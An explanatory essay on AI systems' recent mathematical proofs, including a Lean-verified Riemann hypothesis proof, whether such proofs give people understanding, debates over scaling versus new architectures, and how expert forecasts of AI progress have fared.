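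Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". Verification in Lean is excellent evidence that the hypothesis is true, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than that. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, avoids the argument over the word by dividing the work into stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting the community to absorb it, and giving it a place in the standard theory. When proofs were scarce, success at the first stage usually led to the others, because a mathematician who solved a hard problem tended to develop a technique, train students in it and write the textbook. AI has made the first two stages much faster, so verified proofs that nobody understands can now accumulate.

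Better writing by AI may not fix this. Tao says that current systems dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones, but he also worries about writing that is too smooth. In a human paper, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the author struggled. Removing these signs makes a proof harder to learn from, even though it is easier to read.

### Wide search and short theories

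These proofs may look unfamiliar because AI draws on more of mathematics at once. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Zador, sorts the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The five are the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three proofs by people, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof spans the most fields, 12, and has the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29 percent. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting from names in the files. Five proofs are also too few to show whether the difference comes from AI or from the problem.

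Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search of chess positions. The comparison fits the breadth of Claude's search but probably not how it works. As Klainerman points out, searching all possible proofs is usually hopelessly slow, and AI helps by suggesting promising approaches and changing course when one fails. This is closer to how AlphaGo searched. In the critics' terms, instinct guides the search and Lean does the explicit checking.

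Zador's account of understanding is more persuasive. Like the philosophers who link understanding with compression, he thinks people feel they understand something when their theory of it is small enough to run in their heads. A proof too big for anyone to hold in their head can establish a theorem without giving anyone that feeling.

An experiment on Euclid suggests that current models also use existing theory less compactly than people do. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three models proved all 465 propositions of the *Elements* in order, and could cite only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. Li's team compared the citations with those in a standard English edition, using

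similarity = number of items both proofs cite / number of items either proof cites

If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites A, B, D, E and F, their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Proofs from repeated runs of the same model had an average similarity of about 0.68 to each other, but 0.37 to the human proofs. About 40 percent of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 percent of the human ones. The models tended to argue from these basics where Euclid used a theorem he had already proved.

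Some of this is only a matter of citation, because Euclid often used a definition without citing it. About 68 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs followed the human argument at a different level of detail, and 27 percent took a different route. For the newer models, the share that took a different route was 7 percent with Claude Fable 5.1 and 35 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't consistently rise or fall as models become more capable. Different routes were more common on harder propositions. If the same is true in research, the proofs people most want to understand will also be the least familiar.

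### Answers and new concepts

A proof can be intelligible and still leave the main question open. Klainerman and Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, both use fifth-degree equations as an example. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula using roots can solve them. But x⁵ − 2 = 0 has the solution ⁵√2, while x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has no solution that can be written using roots, and Abel's result didn't explain the difference. Évariste Galois explained it by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory became the basis of much of modern algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

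Gangloff observed in August that the headline results of AI were nearly all witnesses, meaning examples or constructions that settle a question by existing. The unit distance and Jacobian results fit this description well, but the later ones don't. A proof that no method of multiplying matrices beats 9/4 has to cover every possible method, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to cover infinitely many zeros, so no collection of examples could establish either result.

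His deeper claim, that current models recombine existing ideas and don't invent new kinds of object, has held up better. The quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, and Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the full proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But this is a mixed result for critics of scaling, because many people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to require one. If recombination was enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, being unable to create concepts limits performance less than it seemed to. Alpöge draws almost the opposite lesson in his note, where he writes that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that real difficulty is a sign of a bad setup. On his view, a 17-million-line proof gives someone who can find better definitions material to work with.

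### Who has to understand?

Searle would deny that a model understands its own proof, whatever it proved. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test that machines could in principle pass. Under this test, scientists can understand something if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recommend the test because it is based on what someone can do rather than on an inner feeling.

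The unit distance model comes fairly close to this standard. It remarked that numbers of enormous degree might give counterexamples, a qualitative expectation that the detailed proof confirmed. However, the model's written reasoning doesn't prove that it found the answer this way. The evidence on the Riemann proof is weaker. Three AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide, which still had 13 unproved statements after two days of work. Two days is too short to show much about what the same systems could explain in a year.

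People understand the unit distance disproof well and the Riemann proof hardly at all, a difference that depends on people's abilities as well as on the proofs. A system much more intelligent than any human would presumably produce some arguments too long or complicated for us to understand, so human understanding of its arguments can't be a condition for superintelligence.

A system that only wrote unreadable proofs could still surpass every mathematician at proving theorems. But superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive tasks, including finding good explanations, choosing definitions and teaching, so a system that couldn't do these things wouldn't qualify even if it had settled every open problem. It might also run out of material to learn from. Tao points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on the standard theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries, because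 it learned from them. If nobody, human or machine, turns the new proofs into theory, later systems will have a long list of true statements but fewer ideas to build on.

### What the results needed besides pretraining

None of these results came from a model that had only learned to continue text. OpenAI's unit distance model wrote out long reasoning before its answer. Stellar Colosseum carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next and used them to choose new directions. The Navier–Stokes proof involved a huge number of agents, and the Riemann proof took a specialist and Claude about six weeks, with Lean to check the steps. The discoveries therefore support the middle reading of scaling but not the narrow one.

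Famous successes are a biased sample, though. Tao notes that companies announce their successes, stay quiet about failures, and often don't reveal how many attempts they made or how much people helped. A project called First Proof avoids this bias by testing AI on research problems whose contributors know the solutions but have never put them online. In its second round, four AI systems using models available to the public in May attempted ten problems, and experts refereed their answers. Seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is strong evidence that the ability isn't limited to a few lucky cases.

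### Is mathematics a special case?

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check an answer without understanding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers whether models might instead solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

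In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The examiners first marked several of its answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in the human solutions. But physicists had chosen and defined every problem.

For years, Krenn's group has used search programs to design physics experiments, for instance to produce entangled photons, and physicists have built many of the designs in the laboratory. Krenn and Champion say it usually takes weeks to understand why such a design works. So in 2021 Krenn's group introduced Theseus, a program that represents each experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) and removes everything the design doesn't need. People can usually understand the result at once. When Theseus found a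 way to create a certain kind of entanglement between two-level quantum systems, the researchers immediately saw the underlying structure and extended it to systems with more levels.

This is an encouraging precedent for the Riemann proof, since developers can evidently build a search to favour answers that people can use. However, people chose the graphs, recognised the pattern and generalised it. No one has a good automatic measure of a worthwhile idea, either. Krenn's group has collected scientists' ratings of more than four thousand AI-generated research ideas and still can't say what makes one interesting. This gives some force to Klainerman's question of what loss function would lead a system to discover calculus or evolution.

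The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the obstacle in empirical science is deeper than a missing measure. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (Collins), he recalls BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws. It found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler also had to separate the data from the noise. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, even ones beyond human ability, in closed domains such as chess, mathematics and the prediction of protein shapes, where everyone agrees on the objects and rules. At the frontier, scientists invent new language together while still arguing about what to look for and what counts as a result. A language model learns from the words such a community has already produced but isn't a member of it.

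Collins is right that most of AI's successes so far come from domains where people had already defined the problem. His claim about language seems too strong if he means that a model can't invent terms, because Astra made up a new notation for each unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3. The claim is more plausible if it is about communities, since a notation that one model uses for one game is very different from a concept like entropy, which thousands of scientists adopted and revised. But models' exclusion from such communities might be temporary, because AI agents already work in large groups and could take part in a laboratory's arguments if its scientists let them.

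The best counterexample to Collins would be an explanatory theory in an empirical science, proposed by an AI system and accepted by specialists because it accounted for things older theories didn't. AlphaFold helped its makers win a Nobel Prize, but its predictions aren't a new theory of nature, and neither are the physics calculations and experiment designs described above. Chandrasekaran's quantum theory of gravity is a more ambitious attempt, but a physicist directed the work throughout, and other physicists have found serious gaps in the theory.

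## What researchers expect, and how their forecasts have fared

Experiments and proofs haven't settled how far today's methods can go, so many people ask what experts expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the dispute over scaling arguably the central one in AGI forecasting and divides it into two questions: whether bigger training runs will keep adding abilities, and whether those abilities will ever amount to general intelligence. A researcher can say yes to one and no to the other, but surveys rarely separate them.

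### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, 67 percent of them mainly from academia and 19 percent from corporate research (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76 percent doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The results came out in March 2025, six months after OpenAI released its first model trained to reason in writing. Some respondents may have taken "current AI approaches" to mean bigger pretraining runs, the narrow reading of scaling, while others may have included reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

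So the result doesn't show how many respondents reject the middle reading, and it has no bearing on the wide one. LeCun and Silver could both have answered "very unlikely" before they went on to build other neural networks.

Respondents to the same survey seem to favour hybrid systems. Of those who answered a question about human-level reasoning, 61.8 percent thought at least half of the techniques needed for it would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. But only about 55 percent of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so this majority is roughly 160 people. It is also unclear what they would count as symbolic. If a language model generates the steps of a proof and Lean checks them, the combination could be called 10 percent symbolic or 50.

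Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had presented work at leading AI conferences. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, they expected human-level AI by 2047. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the median date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate.

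The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting competitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, AGI means a commercial system that does at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than the 90th-percentile professional. It may cost at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall forecast:

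chance of AGI by 2050 ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent

The chance is about 20 percent by 2039. These numbers are consistent with the AAAI result because the LEAP question allowed for any new algorithm invented this century.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for human-level AI, but they cite no survey to support this. They expect the field to add most of what is missing by developing current methods further, so a supporter of the middle reading could agree with nearly all of their view.

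### Carrying on, or building something else

Amodei and Pachocki expect the present course to continue. Amodei cites steady gains from reinforcement learning, and Pachocki cites falling loss. Hassabis is less sure, giving even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. The companies are also hedging, with OpenAI hiring Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures, as the publication Transformer reports.

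LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. His design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and the main difference from a language model is in what it predicts. Suppose a camera films a car on a windy, tree-lined road. A network that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel spends much of its effort on leaves whose movements nobody could predict. JEPA turns each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding:

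error = (predicted embedding − actual embedding)²

The embedding can leave out the leaves and keep the car's position and speed. But a language model is trained to predict the exact next token, even when the writer could just as well have chosen a synonym.

That freedom also lets the network make perfect predictions by giving every frame the same embedding, but those predictions are useless. Designers have to prevent this, for instance by penalising embeddings that vary too little from one video to another.

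JEPA depends on scale too. Meta trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a child is awake in its first four years. After further training on only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to move unfamiliar objects. Language models similarly need less later training after extensive general training. Suitable video is harder to find than text, and Transformer describes start-ups that pay people to strap cameras to their heads while they cook and do laundry.

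Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, his company for systems that learn only from experience. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program after playing about 44 million games against itself, so this approach also needs scale. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, which running a hospital lacks. To train a system to run one by trial and error, a company would need either a very good simulation or patients willing to accept the system's mistakes.

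Sutskever, who dates the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to twenty years away. Driving illustrates the gap between models and people: a reporter for Transformer passed a driving test after about 50 supervised hours, perhaps 1,500 miles, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles. The comparison is a little unfair because the reporter had already spent years learning to see and move. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general.

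Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubts that language models will reach superintelligence but expects it to arrive anyway. In his 2025 series of posts, *Foom & Doom*, he argued that somebody will find a learning algorithm more like the brain's. His evidence is that people invented language, farming and science without a more advanced species to copy. He thinks such an algorithm might need so little computing power that it could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. If he is right, a plateau in language models would not be a reason to worry less about superintelligence. But nobody has built the algorithm, and it is hard to know how much of human learning depends on what evolution built in.

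Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao want to combine networks with symbolic systems. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, reports that when an engineer asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet, its hybrid system proposed a lattice modelled on butterfly wings. The result doesn't show that the symbolic part was necessary, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's reporter and editor gave it the problem. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such lattices for decades.

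Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have exact concepts and rules. For medicine or law, they would write out the concepts and their connections, use them to generate exercises, and train a small specialist network on those exercises. A coordinating model would pass each question to the right specialists. This could be much cheaper than one giant model. However, somebody has to supply the concepts for every field, and at the frontier of a science the right concepts are often missing.

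### Forecasts that came too early and too late

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He was wrong. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people could learn to play.

Amodei has done better, partly because his early forecast was more modest. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes his 2023 estimate that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. Models reached that standard more or less on time. He later forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. That is a far higher standard, and the 2030 date has not yet passed.

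In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022), Marcus argued that predicting words better isn't the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls that Altman and LeCun publicly ridiculed him. LeCun has since adopted a similar view of language models. The 2022 title was wrong as a forecast about deep learning, since GPT-4 appeared a year later and progress has continued. The narrower claim that enlarging pretraining would not be enough has held up well.

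By February 2025 Marcus had seen the new approach and doubted that it would rescue generative AI. He pointed out that its demonstrations came from mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and expected it to do poorly in the open-ended real world. He was right about where progress would be fastest but badly underestimated how far it would go there. He also made a prediction that others can score when, at the end of 2024, he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not manage eight tasks from a list of ten by the end of 2027. AI systems can already do one of them, turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check, but the list also includes writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

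Marcus told readers in 2025 to expect a major correction in the market, "possibly soon". In a June 2026 interview, LeCun warned that AI companies must raise prices or cut costs to avoid "a big bubble explosion", according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). Neither man gave a date. A crash would be weak evidence about whether scaling can produce superintelligence, because people can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as British railway investors did in the 1840s.

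### The mathematics forecasts

Mathematics is the clearest test because forecasters named particular problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and a question about the Navier–Stokes equations. The table draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) and, for Tao's view, Zador.

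| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hassabis: DeepMind and a team of mathematicians are close to solving one of the problems, within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 20 months later |
| June 2025 | The Clay Institute's president: AI is very far from saying anything serious about any of them | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 17 months later |
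| August–September 2025 | Median LEAP expert: a 10% chance that AI solves one or substantially helps by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | The same proof, about 14 months later |
| October 2026 | Tao: the Riemann hypothesis needs something beyond current AI, with further progress perhaps around 2050 | The same proof, five weeks later |

An event forecast at 10 percent should happen one time in ten, so one surprise doesn't prove that the LEAP experts were badly calibrated. Some of them also gave low numbers because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which made the early dates look almost impossible whatever AI could do.

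Several of the other doubters wrote that solving a Millennium problem would require "entirely new architectures", and some wrote that pattern matching could not supply the necessary creativity. They were predicting how such a problem would be solved, as well as when, and the Riemann proof is strong evidence against that prediction, even though a specialist was guiding Claude.

Tao misjudged what current AI could do with the problem, and his mistake is the most instructive because he knows both the mathematics and the AI systems so well. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks, so they had probably already started when he spoke. In March Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. As far as anyone can yet tell, the proof did rely on such connections.

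### Are experts usually too cautious?

Larger sets of forecasts help to show whether these cases are typical. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks to humanity and related trends. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But the Institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

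LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when they forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80 percent instead of the usual 50. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

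Some forecasts have been accurate or too aggressive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was too fast. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that events are moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, something predicted for October 2027 would happen between about January and November 2028. This is a small error for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, though its most dramatic predictions are for dates still to come.

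Forecasters also seem to follow recent news. In the sample in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only one person moved their date for AGI earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If opinion swings this much with each year's models, a survey from early 2025 is a poor guide to what the same people think now.

### Money and selection

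*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Commercial interest is an obvious explanation for this gap. As Fortune (2025) points out, predictions that AGI is near help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and energy.

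Sceptics have commercial interests too. LeCun, Silver, Sutskever and Cao all run companies whose value depends partly on existing methods falling short. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's company, predicted in March that within six months every company would "call itself a world model to raise funding". University researchers would also benefit if new ideas mattered more than size, because few of them can afford a frontier training run. People at the big AI companies, however, often went there because they already believed in scaling.

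A person's employer may affect their forecast less than this suggests. On the Millennium question, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers gave broadly similar forecasts, and the large disagreements were within the groups.

Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform. In October, someone at Anthropic who knew about Alpöge's project had better evidence about AI and the Riemann hypothesis than Tao did. This inside knowledge is a reason to take their predictions about their models over the next few months seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about superintelligence, which nobody has seen in a laboratory.
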